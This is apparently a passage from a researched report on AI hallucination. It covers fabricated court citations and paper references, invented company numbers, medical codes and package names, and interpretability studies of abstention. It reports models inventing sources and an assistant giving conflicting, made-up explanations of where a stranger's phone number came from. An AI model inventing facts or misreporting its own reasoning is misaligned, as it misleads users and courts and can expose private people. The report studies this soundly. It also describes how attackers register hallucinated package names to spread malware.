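Legal research tools that search real cases before answering make fewer of these errors, but Magesh and colleagues still found error rates of 17% to 33% in such tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters. They counted an answer as hallucinated if it was wrong or if a source it cited did not support it, so these rates can include answers that did not invent a case.

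Such errors can arise at several points. A search ranks cases partly by how closely their wording matches the question, but a case's legal force depends on which court decided it and whether a later court has overruled it. The best match may therefore be a real decision that no longer applies. Judges also often describe the losing side's argument at length before rejecting it, and a model can mistake that argument for the ruling. If the user's question contains a false assumption, the search will still return cases on the same subject, and the model may read them as supporting the assumption.

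In each of these situations, a check would show that the citation exists, as it did for *In re Rimstat*. The tool could also have said it found no case on the point.

Turning on search in a general-purpose model doesn't guarantee better references either. When Xu and colleagues enabled search together with step-by-step reasoning, they found no consistent change in how often the 13 models they tested gave invalid references. But they reached the models through an outside service and note that its settings may not have activated each company's full search tools, so the result is weak evidence about how the same models behave in the companies' own apps.

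Many lawyers don't use specialized tools. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) cites an industry survey which found that most legal professionals use general-purpose AI at work.

### What a count of court cases measures

Incidents such as *Mata* show that chatbots invent sources in ordinary use, not only in tests designed to make them do it. Counting the incidents doesn't reveal how often this happens, because a fabricated citation has to get through several stages before anyone can count it. The number of recorded incidents is roughly the product of four quantities:

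recorded incidents = requests for sources × share answered with an invention × share of inventions the user leaves in × share that someone detects and records

Training most directly affects how often a model invents a citation when asked for one. If better training halved that rate while requests tripled, recorded incidents would still rise by 50%, provided that users and courts behaved as before. Recorded incidents could also fall because users checked more carefully, with no change in the models.

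Damien Charlotin, a researcher who teaches at HEC Paris, keeps the largest collection of court incidents. It had reached 2,334 cases by late November 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). An earlier version listed 1,352. *AI Hallucination Cases* includes decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on hallucinated material, along with a few in which AI use was only alleged. Charlotin does not try to cover every false citation in court filings.

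The number of new cases is more informative than a running total, which can only grow. Robert gives 462 new cases for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second and 376 for the third, a drop of 19% from the first quarter to the third. There were 117 in the fourth quarter by November 23. At that pace the quarter would end at about 200, although some cases probably take a while to reach the database.

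Charlotin largely credits better models and tools for the decline, which is plausible, especially since AI use in law seems to be growing. Hicks cites a survey in which 96% of law firms' summer associates reported using AI at work, up from 80% a year earlier. If requests rose while incidents fell, at least one of the other three quantities must have fallen. But publicity about penalties could also explain part of the decline, because it gives lawyers a strong reason to check their citations.

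Figures for law firms are also hard to apply to the whole database. Hicks notes that most of its cases involve people representing themselves, and nobody knows how many of them use chatbots. They may also be less able than lawyers to check a citation or recognize a decision that makes no sense.

A British collection shows a similar mix. Lee (2026) knew of only two or three UK cases in February 2025, but *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* had 100 entries by October 2026. By a provisional count, 64% involved people or companies without a lawyer, or lawyers representing themselves. Another 18% involved lawyers or law-firm teams, and the rest were mixed or unclear. Employment tribunals accounted for 24% of entries, more than any other type of court or tribunal.

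Lee includes confirmed, suspected and disputed cases and warns that an entry doesn't prove that anyone used AI. The total also counts research entries, which may not all be separate judgments. Lee had expected better technology to have largely solved the problem by now, but still considers it significant. Charlotin thinks there are not that many cases, "all things considered". Both views are compatible with the figures, since neither collection shows how many filings used AI without a problem.

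The cause of a false citation can remain uncertain, as in a recent case involving the Crown Prosecution Service, the main public prosecutor in England and Wales. A child was challenging a decision to continue prosecuting him, and the prosecution's written record of that decision referred three times to a 2024 authority, *R v J*. *CPS puts another fictitious case before High Court* (Rose, 2026) reports that everyone agreed *R v J* does not exist.

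The prosecutor responsible said the citation was an error and that she had meant *R v JTB*, a real decision from 2009. The child's lawyers replied that the legal principles in the record couldn't be found in that case either. The judges called the matter "unsatisfactory" but concluded that it did not affect the outcome. They did not say how the citation got into the record.

Someone may have made an ordinary mistake with the name, or a chatbot may have invented a recent case with a short, generic name. The judgment doesn't establish which happened. In July, the service admitted that AI had produced false cases in its filings for an extradition appeal. Both incidents show a failure to check, but only the July one is clear evidence about AI.

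### Counting references that match no paper

Research papers offer a better way to estimate the effect of AI, because researchers can compare the same kinds of papers from before and after chatbots became popular. Zhao, Wang and colleagues made this comparison in *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (2026), using 111 million references from 2.5 million papers. The papers came from the preprint collections arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN, and from PubMed Central, a library of published biomedical research.

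The researchers searched two large databases for each reference's title and found matches for 95.1%. A language model then removed items that were probably not academic works, such as news articles, and corrected titles that the software had extracted badly. The researchers then searched Google Scholar and labelled the references that still had no match "unmatched".

A genuine reference may go unmatched because it has an unusual title or cites something that no database lists. Zhao, Wang and colleagues therefore used the unmatched rate before the spread of language models as a baseline and counted only the excess above it. The rate was fairly stable until late 2022 and then climbed. By August 2025 the excess was 0.39% of references on arXiv, 0.21% on bioRxiv, 1.91% on SSRN and 0.27% in PubMed Central.

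The four collections would gain an estimated 146,932 hallucinated references in 2025. This figure is less exact than it looks, because the data end in August and the estimate assumes that the trend continued. It also assumes that ordinary errors stayed at their earlier level. But it misses any reference that combines a real title with false authors or a false year, so the true number of faulty AI-written references may well be higher.

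The steepest rise in invented references began in mid-2024, about 18 months after ChatGPT's release. If the count had depended mainly on how often models invent references, it should have risen fastest earlier, when models were weaker. Zhao, Wang and colleagues suggest that the rise came with the arrival of AI search and research assistants that add citations automatically, which probably means people began to get more of their references from AI.

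On arXiv, subfields with more signs of AI-assisted writing also had higher rates of hallucinated references, with a correlation of 0.44. Papers in which at least half the references were unmatched became only slightly more common, while the number with a small share of unmatched references grew much faster. This suggests that many authors are accepting some of a chatbot's suggestions without checking them, rather than a few authors generating whole papers.

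Where the names on the invented references matched real researchers, those researchers had published 69% more papers than those named on comparable real references, and their work had 58% more citations. Such names appear more often in the training text, so a model is more likely to produce them when it fills in an author. The years in the *Mata* citations also follow a pattern in the training text. These patterns help explain what a model writes in place of a missing fact, but not why it doesn't answer "I don't know."

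Invalid references existed before chatbots did. Xu and colleagues examined 56,381 papers from eight conferences on AI and computer security. Between 0.76% and 0.98% of papers contained an invalid citation in each year from 2020 to 2024, and the share rose to 1.61% in 2025.

One of their examples is a 2022 security paper that cites "Heimdallr", supposedly presented at a conference the year before. The researchers searched that conference's full proceedings and found no such paper. In another example, 16 papers cite a real paper, "AugMix", under the same wrong title. The researchers traced the error to the citation button on OpenReview, a website that conferences use for peer review. Repeated errors of this kind would look like something a model often invents to anyone who didn't trace them.

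Xu and colleagues found no clear rise in invented citations until 2025, while Zhao, Wang and colleagues found one from 2023. The two studies cover different fields, and one counts papers while the other counts references. Conferences also publish papers months after authors write them. Both groups concluded that the increase is real, but neither can identify the model behind any particular reference.

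In separate tests of 13 models, Xu and colleagues found that the share of invalid references ranged from 14% for DeepSeek's model to 95% for Tencent's Hunyuan. The number of invented references that reach print therefore depends heavily on which models authors use, and no audit of published papers records which models were used.

### Fifty-three papers that passed review

GPTZero, a company that makes AI-detection software, scanned 4,841 of the 5,290 papers accepted at NeurIPS 2025, one of the leading AI conferences. Its staff checked what the software flagged and reported 100 fabricated references in 53 papers. Three to five experts had reviewed each paper. Ansari (2026), in *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review*, sorted the 100 references by how they were wrong.

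Ansari classed 66 of the citations as total fabrications, with no connection to any real work, and 27 as mixtures of real and false details. One of the mixtures lists nine real power-systems researchers who published together in 2020, but gives the wrong title, volume and page numbers. Most of the remaining seven had either a real identifier attached to the wrong paper or placeholder text that nobody had filled in.

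This seems to conflict with İlter's audit, in which most of the fabricated references were assembled partly from real publications, but the disagreement may be smaller than it looks. Ansari also gave each reference a second label. For 29 of the 100, that label meant a real identifier that leads to a different paper, and often the first label was "total fabrication". By Ansari's own definition, a total fabrication should contain no real identifier, so the figure of 66 is probably too high. Ansari also did all the sorting alone.

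Two references contained placeholders. One lists "Firstname Lastname and Others" as its authors and marks the web address or identifier as "to be updated". That makes it closer to an abstention than the other 98, because readers can see that details are missing. The paper's authors and reviewers still let it through. Published papers are a biased sample of what models write, because careful authors have probably removed many other placeholders, which are easy to spot, while convincing inventions are more likely to survive.

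Another false reference, to a computer-vision paper called "Neuralrgb-d", had already appeared in an early version of a different paper. Ansari suggests that a model learned the reference from that paper and repeated it. If so, the model accurately reproduced a mistake in its training text. But a person could also have copied the reference, or similar models could have invented it separately for two people.

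Most of the 53 papers contained only one or two fabricated references, which makes them hard for reviewers to notice. Zhao, Wang and colleagues also found fabricated references spread thinly across papers. In a survey by Xu and colleagues, 41.5% of 94 researchers admitted to copying reference entries without checking them. Of the 30 who answered as reviewers, 76.7% said they did not check references thoroughly. The respondents were volunteers describing their own habits, so the true figures may be worse.

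Other safeguards catch few of these references. Zhao, Wang and colleagues estimate that 78.8% of nonexistent references submitted to arXiv get past its moderators, who don't set out to check reference lists. They also followed 2,241 bioRxiv preprints with unmatched references through to publication and found that 85.3% of those references remained in the published versions.

### How checking changes the count

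Automatic checking can find more fabricated references, but it also flags real ones. Suppose 100 of 10,000 references are fabricated. A checker that performed as well as Claude Opus 4.7 did in the test by Kim and colleagues would flag about 91 of them, along with about 1,525 real references. Only about 6% of its warnings would be correct, so someone would have to check each one.

Access to databases doesn't necessarily solve this. When Kim and colleagues let GPT-5.1 look references up, the share of false references it caught rose from 84% to 97%, but the share of real ones it wrongly flagged also rose, from 41% to 48%. The model tended to reject a reference as soon as one search found no match. A rule-based program combined with a language model did much better, wrongly flagging about 4% of real references, but the researchers had developed the program alongside the test and treat this result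 as a best case.

Checking flagged references takes a lot of work. The software used by Xu and colleagues flagged 2,530 references. Sixteen assistants spent about a month reviewing them and found that 1,301 were valid academic references and 490 pointed to websites and other nonacademic sources. The remaining 739 were invalid. Counting every flagged reference as invalid would have more than tripled that number.

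Kim and colleagues also found that the ranking of checkers changed depending on whether citing a real paper with inaccurate details counted as a hallucination, and conferences haven't agreed on whether it should. Some have begun to act on such checks anyway. ICLR, another large AI conference, screened submissions for 2026 and rejected papers with confirmed hallucinations. Such screening may at first increase the number of recorded incidents by finding more of them, then reduce it as authors start to check their citations.

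No count of incidents includes the requests that a model declined. If a chatbot had answered "I don't know" when Schwartz asked for cases on his point, he would have had nothing false to file, and no database would have recorded the exchange. Rewarding "I don't know" in training should change how often models decline instead of inventing an answer. To measure that change, researchers need records of users' requests and the model's replies, including abstentions.

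## Made-up codes, registration numbers and other identifiers

An identifier is a string that an organization assigns to one company, clinical trial, diagnosis or web page to distinguish it from others. Identifiers are the clearest example of details that models invent, because their values are mostly arbitrary. In *Mata*, the volume number of an invented citation nearly determined the year, but you can't work out the company number of a bakery in Leeds from anything else about the bakery.

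### What a guess at a number is worth

A company registered in England or Wales usually has an eight-digit number. Eight digits allow 100 million combinations, so a model that has learned only the format has a 1 in 100 million chance of writing the right number. But the British register lists more than five million companies, so the same guess has about a 1 in 20 chance of belonging to some other company.

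In practice, a made-up number is more likely than that to match another company. The registrar issues numbers roughly in order and has not reached 20 million, so the numbers in a model's training text mostly begin with 0 or 1. A guess in that range has about a 1 in 4 chance of matching another company, but only a 1 in 20 million chance of being right. A user who checks only that the number exists could easily accept a wrong one.

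The next table compares blind guesses under binary grading, on the assumption that a model asked for a year can usually narrow it down to about ten possible years.

| Detail requested | Chance that a guess is right | Points gained per 1,000 guesses | Chance of at least one success in 16 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year | 1 in 10 | 100 | 81% |
| Birthday | 1 in 365 | 2.7 | 4% |
| Eight-digit company number | 1 in 100 million | 0.00001 | 0.00002% |

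The last row is a problem for the view that grading teaches models to guess. As Kalai and colleagues proved, guessing a company number scores better on average than answering "I don't know", but the advantage is one point per 100 million questions, which is too small for any developer to notice in a benchmark score.

Reinforcement learning with exact checking and binary grading hardly encourages a model to invent company numbers, though it doesn't discourage the habit either. In common versions of the method, the model makes several attempts at each question, and training strengthens the ones that score above the group's average. If all 16 attempts at a company number score 0, guesses and abstentions alike, none is above the average and training has nothing to strengthen.

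### Where the habit could come from

A model that invents company numbers must therefore have learned to do so in some other way, possibly from easier questions. Guessing a year succeeds often enough for training to reinforce it, and the model may learn to answer every request for a specific detail, even when a guess is almost certain to be wrong. Nobody seems to have tested this with identifiers, but fabricated citations barely increased during reinforcement learning in Naboulsi's experiment, which is some evidence against it.

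Judges who check only the format would have a much larger effect. They would give any well-formed number full credit, raising the value of a blind guess from a hundred-millionth of a point to a whole point. For a year, checking only the format raises that value just tenfold. The evidence that judges check only the format is indirect. Reward models give lower scores to hedged answers, but Naboulsi's simple evaluator showed no clear preference for a convincing format. There seems to be no published test in which judges choose between a false registration number and an honest "I don't know".

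Example answers could teach a model to invent identifiers even without a judge rewarding it. People who write "company number" in a document nearly always write the number next, and a model that imitates them learns to follow the phrase with digits. This fits Naboulsi's finding that more than half of the rise in fabricated citations came with supervised fine-tuning, although the study didn't test registration numbers.

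A form or program may also require a value. In the Phare benchmark, models often made up details that a tool required but the user hadn't supplied. Tests of medical codes show more clearly how much such a requirement matters.

### Medical codes

Hospitals bill using standard codes for diagnoses and procedures. In *Large Language Models Are Poor Medical Coders*, Soroush, Glicksberg and colleagues (2024) gave several models the official descriptions of more than 27,000 codes and told them to produce the code that matched each one. The table shows the results for GPT-4, which did best, as shares of all its answers.

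| Code system | Right code | Real code for something else | Nonexistent code |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICD-9-CM (older diagnosis codes) | 46% | 52% | 2% |
| ICD-10-CM (newer diagnosis codes) | 34% | 54% | 12% |
| CPT (procedure codes) | 50% | 47% | 3% |

Most of GPT-4's errors were real codes for something else, so checking whether the codes existed would not have caught them. The weakest model, Llama2-70b Chat, gave nonexistent codes in 30% to 45% of its answers.

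These codes are less arbitrary than company numbers. An ICD code becomes more specific with each character, and the models most often went wrong after getting the first three right. They also did better on codes the hospital used often, which Soroush and colleagues attribute to how often those codes appear in training text. The models sometimes repeated the same wrong code. For nearly all of them, the most repeated wrong procedure code was 84120, a urine test for porphyrins, and the researchers found no pattern that explained these repeated errors.

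All of this suggests that the models lack knowledge that training can supply. *Enhancing medical coding efficiency through domain-specific fine-tuned large language models* reports that training on 74,260 pairs of ICD-10 codes and descriptions raised exact matches from under 1% to 97%. An arbitrary code is hard to guess, but a model can memorize it if it sees the code with its description during training.

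The same is true of clinical trial numbers, which have eight digits after the letters NCT. Fezzi (2026), in *Leakage, Recall and the Limits of Temporal Holdouts*, showed four models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5, the designs of 675 cancer trials without the titles or numbers. The models had to say whether they recognized each trial and, if so, give its number. They gave the exact number for 43% to 69% of the trials, which would be impossible by chance. All of these trials had published results, so the models had probably seen more about them than about most trials. The recall rates also don't show how often a model gave a wrong number instead of none. There seem to be no published tests for patent and company numbers.

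Born, Kambhatla and colleagues (2026), in *Profiling Hallucinations in Frontier LLMs for Entity Linking to Medical Ontologies*, came closest to testing a required field. They gave three models hospital discharge summaries and asked for codes from SNOMED CT, a large system of medical terms. In one version, the models chose which phrases to code. In another, they had to code every phrase on a list they were given. In a third, the models chose the phrases, software found the five closest real codes for each, and the models picked one.

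The table shows the share of codes that were not in the US edition of SNOMED CT. The figures in brackets count each distinct code once.

| Model | Chose its own phrases | Had to code every phrase | Picked from five real codes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 13.6% (28.3%) | 14.3% (38.2%) | 0% (0%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 10.9% (24.9%) | 13.6% (34.5%) | 0.003% (0.02%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17.8% (34.5%) | 19.3% (52.5%) | 0.003% (0.02%) |

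Requiring a code for every phrase made all three models worse, but only by 0.7 to 2.7 percentage points of all codes. When they could leave phrases uncoded, they missed at least 45% of the phrases that had a code, and more than a tenth of the codes they gave still didn't exist. A required field therefore seems to add to the problem without being its main cause.

Even that is uncertain. A further version let the models choose which phrases to code but made them report each phrase's exact position in the text. In that version, both Claude models gave a larger share of distinct nonexistent codes than when they had to code every phrase. Some of the nonexistent codes were retired or came from another country's edition, so the models hadn't invented all of them.

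How common a concept was had almost no correlation (−0.04) with how often a model gave it a nonexistent code. Rarity may affect whether a model can produce the right code more than what it produces when it can't.

### Package names that keep coming back

Programmers install shared software packages by name. If a model generates the name of a package that doesn't exist, an attacker can register that name and publish malware under it, so that anyone who uses the name to install the package installs the malware.

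In *We Have a Package for You!* (2024), Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues had 16 models write 576,000 pieces of code. On average, 5.2% of the packages named by commercial models did not exist, compared with 21.7% for open models. The researchers then reran 500 prompts that had produced a false name, ten times each. The same false name came back all ten times in 43% of cases and not at all in 39%.

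A model that picked company numbers at random would almost never repeat one. The recurring package names must come from something stable in the model, most likely what it has learned about how people name packages. A name usually describes what the package does, so a model can often predict it correctly and be rewarded for guessing. If a guessing habit does spread from easy questions to ones the model can't answer, package names are a plausible place for it to start.

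Newer models have the same problem. Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, gave the same prompts to five models released between October 2025 and March 2026 and found that 3.6% to 5.0% of their package mentions were false, about the same rate as the commercial models of 2024. Of the 2,282 distinct false names, 104 were invented by all five models. These 104 are less than 5% of the distinct names but account for about 42% of all false mentions.

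More than half of the shared names are one character away from a real package. Churilov suggests that models learn some of them from tutorials that refer to a package by an informal name, and produce others by extending a naming convention too far. Either way, the model would have learned something false, and rewarding "I don't know" would help only if the model could detect its own uncertainty.

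A model can sometimes recognize names it has made up. Spracklen and colleagues asked four models whether particular names were valid Python packages, mixing real names with false ones that the model itself had produced. Three of the four were right more than 75% of the time, while the fourth, CodeLlama, classified most names as valid. The three better models had some information that would have helped them avoid false names, but they had not used it when writing code.

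Attackers have registered few of these names so far. Within about six months, someone had registered 25 of the 2,282 false names in Churilov's study, at least one of them with malware. The models also suggested at least 23 names that had hosted malware in the past.

### Web addresses and bibliography fields

Models with web search also invent identifiers. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, checked the links given by eight models with search and two research agents, which run many searches to write a long report. They counted a link as invented if it didn't work and the Internet Archive had never saved a copy of the page. By this measure, between 3.0% and 13.3% of links were invented. Rao and colleagues call these figures lower bounds, but they could be too high, because a dead link to a real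 page would count as invented if the archive had missed the page.

Google's research agent had the highest rate, at 13.3%, and OpenAI's had one of the lowest, at 3.5%. For four OpenAI models with search, the archive had no copy of any of the dead links. For the two Claude models, about three-fifths of the dead links led to pages that had once existed. Rao and colleagues think the Claude models probably copied addresses from slightly outdated search results, while the four OpenAI models may have written addresses that no search had returned.

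*BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* tested three models with web search on writing bibliography entries for 931 papers. The entries were in BibTeX, a format that still works if some fields are missing, so a model could leave out a value. The models left out 10.1% of the values they should have given and invented 1.8%. They omitted 16.0% of DOIs and 24.9% of journal issue numbers.

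Models sometimes leave a field blank instead of inventing a value. The study had no version in which every field was compulsory, so it can't show how much the freedom to omit fields helped. Models still invented 4.5% of page numbers, although they could have left those out too. The share of correct DOIs fell from 90.0% for famous papers to 52.2% for recent ones, so search evidently didn't make up for everything the models had never learned.

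### A stranger's phone number

A phone number that a model invents or misattributes can also belong to a private individual. *The Guardian* reported in June 2025 that a man had asked Meta's WhatsApp assistant for the customer service number of TransPennine Express, a rail company. The assistant gave him the private mobile number of a man unconnected to the company. When asked where the number came from, it gave conflicting explanations, including that it had generated the number from patterns. Meta said that the number was publicly available online and had the same first five digits as the company's real one.

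The model may have remembered the stranger's number from a web page and attached it to the wrong name. Or it may have known how the company's number began and made up the rest. If it knew the first five of the eleven digits in a British mobile number, a guess at the last six would have a one in a million chance of being right, and a much higher chance of reaching someone else. Meta's statement fits both explanations. The assistant's own account doesn't settle which is right, because a model can make up explanations too. It would have been best to look up the company's number, but even "I don't know" would have been better than the answer it gave.

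### Lookups, check digits and blank fields

A lookup tool can remove most invented identifiers. Rao and colleagues gave three models a small program that checks whether a link works and whether the Internet Archive has a copy. The share of dead links in the final answers fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The program couldn't classify another 10% to 20% of links, mostly because websites blocked it. The model also has to act on the results. GPT-5-nano, a smaller model, kept proposing addresses that the program had already flagged, sometimes for up to 14 rounds.

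When models revised their bibliography entries using records from a reference database, the share with no errors also rose, from 50.9% to 78.3%.

But a lookup can replace an invented identifier with a real one that is wrong. In the test by Born and colleagues, when GPT-5.2 picked from five real codes, it gave no nonexistent ones, but the share of its codes that matched the reference answers fell from 72% to 16%. The search was simple, and some of the reference answers came from a product of the researchers' own company, so better tools might do much better. The result still shows that a model can stop inventing codes without becoming more accurate.

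Lehmann, Wilhelmy and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing GPT-5 for Operation-Procedure-Code-Extraction from Operative Reports in Meningioma Surgery*, found something similar with German procedure codes. They gave GPT-5 reports of 100 brain operations. Without reference material, it coded 44 reports correctly and produced 105 hallucinations, a count that includes real codes applied to the wrong procedure. When GPT-5 had the official 662-page catalogue, hallucinations fell to 51, but it still coded only 44 reports correctly. To choose the right codes from the catalogue, it also needed selection rules and examples from earlier reports, which raised the number of correct reports to 86 and cut hallucinations to 6.

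Guessing also becomes more worthwhile when a model has search results to choose from. In *Large language models as medical code selectors*, de Almeida, de Camargo and colleagues (2026) gave 33 models 437 clinical expressions in Brazilian Portuguese, each with a list of search results, and asked for the matching primary-care code. The prompt told the models to leave the answer empty if nothing on the list fit. Most models rarely gave nonexistent codes, but they seldom left the answer empty, and some picked a code even for an unintelligible expression. For about half of the wrong answers the researchers analyzed, none of the search results was right.

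For a typical expression, four of the top ten results were acceptable, so a random pick from those ten would have been right about 40% of the time. Under binary grading, that is a much stronger reason to guess than a 1 in 100 million chance, so a developer who adds a lookup tool may need to reward blank answers more than before.

A check digit is calculated from the other digits in a number, so software can reject many false numbers without consulting a register, though it catches fewer than a lookup would. SNOMED CT codes have a check digit, but British company numbers don't. A single check digit catches about nine in ten random strings, but if a model could do the calculation, all its invented numbers would pass. The check also can't catch a real number attached to the wrong company, because all real numbers pass.

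An optional field doesn't require an answer, but the results for primary-care codes show that models may fill it in anyway unless they have learned to leave it blank. Teaching them to leave company numbers blank instead of guessing should barely reduce accuracy, because so few blind guesses would have been right. If the field is a year, it could lose up to one correct answer in ten.

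## What happens inside the model when it names a source it does not know

Researchers at Anthropic asked Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from 2024, to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher. It answered "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a real and famous paper that Karpathy did not co-write. When the researchers asked the same question about Josh Batson, a less famous researcher, the model replied that it could not confidently name one.

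The two requests differed only in the name, so the rest of the wording can't be why the model abstained in one case and not the other. In March 2025 the researchers published an account of what differed inside the model.

### A default that a familiar name switches off

The researchers worked with features, which are patterns of internal activity that tend to appear with one concept, such as basketball or an unfamiliar name. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues describe the method, which begins by training a more readable approximation of what the hard-to-interpret parts of the model compute. The researchers then draw a graph of the features that made the model's next word more or less likely. Because the graph describes an approximation, they test it by strengthening or weakening features and checking whether the output changes as expected.

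The process is easiest to follow with a simpler question. When the researchers gave Haiku the words "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" as plain text, it continued with pickleball, as a base model would. When they asked in a conversation which sport Michael Batkin plays, it apologized and gave no sport. The graphs suggest that it decides as follows:

1. The format of a conversation activates "can't answer" features, whatever the question is about. If nothing interferes, they lead to an apology.
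2. A name activates "unknown name" features, which strengthen the "can't answer" features.
3. If the name belongs to someone the model has learned a lot about, such as Michael Jordan, "known answer" features become active and suppress both of the other groups.
4. Other features can then supply the answer, such as basketball.

The third step went wrong for Karpathy. His name activated several of the "known answer" features, though more weakly than Jordan's did, and these suppressed the "can't answer" features. But the "known answer" features seem to have responded to the familiar name, not to a memory of any paper he wrote. Once the model was going to give a title, a famous deep learning paper was a plausible guess for a researcher known for deep learning.

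The researchers could reverse the model's behavior by changing the "known answer" features.

| Question | Usual response | Change to "known answer" features | New response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michael Batkin's sport | Abstains | Strengthened | A seemingly random sport, in some cases chess |
| Michael Jordan's sport | Basketball | Weakened | Sometimes a word such as "Hypothetical" |
| A paper by Josh Batson | Abstains | Strengthened | An invented answer |
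| A paper by Andrej Karpathy | Wrong title | Weakened | Abstains, if the change is large enough |

This is good evidence that these features affect whether the model abstains, but not a complete explanation. Activating the "unknown name" features did not make the model abstain on the question about Jordan, as one might expect it to from the graph. The changes also had to be large compared with the features' normal activity. The researchers concluded they had found only part of the mechanism, and they had examined only a few questions in one model.

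### Where the sense of familiarity comes from

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, had already found similar features in Google's Gemma 2 models. They asked the models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got every fact wrong. Then they looked for features that were active almost only for one group. One feature responded to Wilson Brown, a player they had made up, and to the nonexistent film "20 Angry Men", while another responded to LeBron James and "12 Angry Men".

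Strengthening the "unknown" feature in the 2-billion-parameter chat model made it abstain on almost all of 100 questions about unknown names, and also on a question about a famous basketball player. Strengthening the "known" feature made the model invent details about Wilson Brown, but reduced abstention only slightly across all the questions. The effects were weaker in the 9-billion-parameter version and in Llama 3.1 8B.

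The "unknown" feature affects whether the model abstains, and it also interferes with recall. To answer a question about a person, certain parts of the network attend to the name and retrieve facts connected with it. When Ferrando and colleagues strengthened the feature, those parts attended less to the name.

Ferrando and colleagues identified these features in the base model and then used them to change the chat model's behavior. They concluded that chat training had repurposed an existing mechanism. On this account, a model learns to tell familiar names from unfamiliar ones during text prediction, and post-training links the unfamiliar ones to the answer "I don't know". The Haiku results fit this too, since the model guessed a sport in plain text but abstained in a conversation, where post-training had reduced hallucination.

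### Models that have the signal but never abstain

Post-training doesn't always make that connection. Brzezinka (2026), in *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models*, asked models to identify Polish people and places, some real and some invented. Before each answer began, a probe used the model's internal activity to estimate whether the name was real. The table shows the largest model from each of four families. The scores use the same scale as Naboulsi's citation probe, from 0.5 (guessing) to 1 (perfect).

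| Model | Probe score | Abstained on real names | Abstained on invented names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-12B | 0.87 | 533 of 1,200 answers | 246 of 400 answers |
| Bielik-11B | 0.93 | 0 of 1,200 | 0 of 400 |
| PLLuM-12B | 0.90 | 0 of 1,200 | 0 of 400 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.86 | 0 of 1,200 | 0 of 400 |

The three models that never abstained had about as much information about which names were real as the one that did abstain, so missing information can't explain why they never abstained. Part of the probe's score may reflect how natural a name looks, because a classifier given only the letters scored 0.79.

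Brzezinka also changed the familiarity signal in Gemma-4-12B, using questions about athletes. Pushing it toward "unfamiliar" raised abstention on well-known athletes from 24% to 100%. Pushing it toward "familiar" lowered abstention on obscure and invented athletes from 73% to 0%, and the model wrote fluent biographies of people who don't exist. Random changes of the same size never produced an abstention and often garbled the text. The test covered only 42 athletes of each kind, and Brzezinka had used the same athletes to find the signal.

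How often Gemma abstained depended on the type of subject as well as its familiarity. It abstained in 52% to 64% of its answers about real people, depending on their profession, but in only 3% of its answers about real cities. Brzezinka attributes this difference to a policy of caution about biographies.

Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, found that Qwen3-1.7B abstained on 147 of 784 questions, all about events after its training data ended. It never abstained on questions about obscure older facts, though it got about two-thirds of them wrong. It seems to have learned to abstain when a question looks too recent rather than when it lacks the answer.

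Kazei concludes that Qwen3-1.7B answers by default and needs a specific signal to abstain, the reverse of what the researchers found in Haiku. Kazei suggests that post-training determines whether a model answers or abstains by default. Llama 3.2 3B, for example, abstained on 97.5% of the recent questions it failed to answer correctly.

This difference also appears across larger groups of models. *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You* (2026) tested models with *NameRank*, a measure of how well they recognize people. Some often abstained, while others always wrote a confident biography. The comparison covered only the models' answers, so it can't show whether those that always did so had a signal they didn't use.

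All these results fit the view that post-training can leave a model with no tendency to say "I don't know". They don't show that a reward caused this, because a model might behave the same way if its supervised fine-tuning data contained no examples of such answers.

### Neurons that predict false answers

Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *H-Neurons*, studied models while they wrote false answers, rather than before they answered, as the familiarity studies do. They asked six models each trivia question ten times and, for each model, kept 1,000 questions it always got right and 1,000 it always got wrong. They then measured how much each neuron, a single unit in the network, contributed while the model wrote the answer, and trained a classifier to predict false answers from as few neurons as possible.

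The classifiers needed fewer than one neuron in a thousand. Gao and colleagues call these H-neurons, for hallucination. On new trivia questions, the classifiers were right 70% to 84% of the time, compared with 56% to 68% for classifiers that used the same number of randomly chosen neurons. Most of them also worked on biomedical questions and on questions about things that don't exist, such as who makes an invented medicine. But for Llama-3.1-8B, accuracy on the invented things was 43%, worse than chance.

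Gao and colleagues then made these neurons more or less active. Making them more active generally made the models more likely to:

- accept a false premise, such as that cats have feathers
- follow misleading information in the prompt
- abandon a correct answer when the user objected
- help with harmful requests.

They call this over-compliance, the tendency to satisfy a request at the expense of truth or safety, and argue that guessing is one form of it. If they are right, the instruction-following and incentive explanations partly describe the same thing inside the model. Rewarding the model for guessing and training it to follow instructions could both strengthen a general tendency to give people what they asked for.

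Later tests seem to weaken the claim that a few specific neurons are responsible. Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, repeated the search in two models with 4 billion parameters. They could again predict false answers from a few neurons, but 19 of the 22 neurons selected in one model behaved much like others that the method had not selected. The method picks a few representatives from large groups of similar neurons, so a different sample of questions can produce a different set.

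Their interventions also had little effect. Switching off the selected neurons lowered accuracy on trivia from 49.6% to 47.2%, while switching off random ones lowered it to 48.2%. This isn't a clear test of over-compliance, because the scoring counted abstentions as wrong and the selection could include neurons that predict correct answers. Either could keep accuracy from rising even if some of the selected neurons caused errors.

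The neurons also don't seem to work equally well for every subject. Vaddi and Vaddi (2026), in *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, tested five models in six areas, including law, finance and computer code. The classifiers scored 0.783 within the area they were trained on but only 0.563 in a different one, which is little better than guessing. Neurons found with trivia questions may therefore fail to detect an invented court case. Naboulsi's probe for true and false statements also failed on citations.

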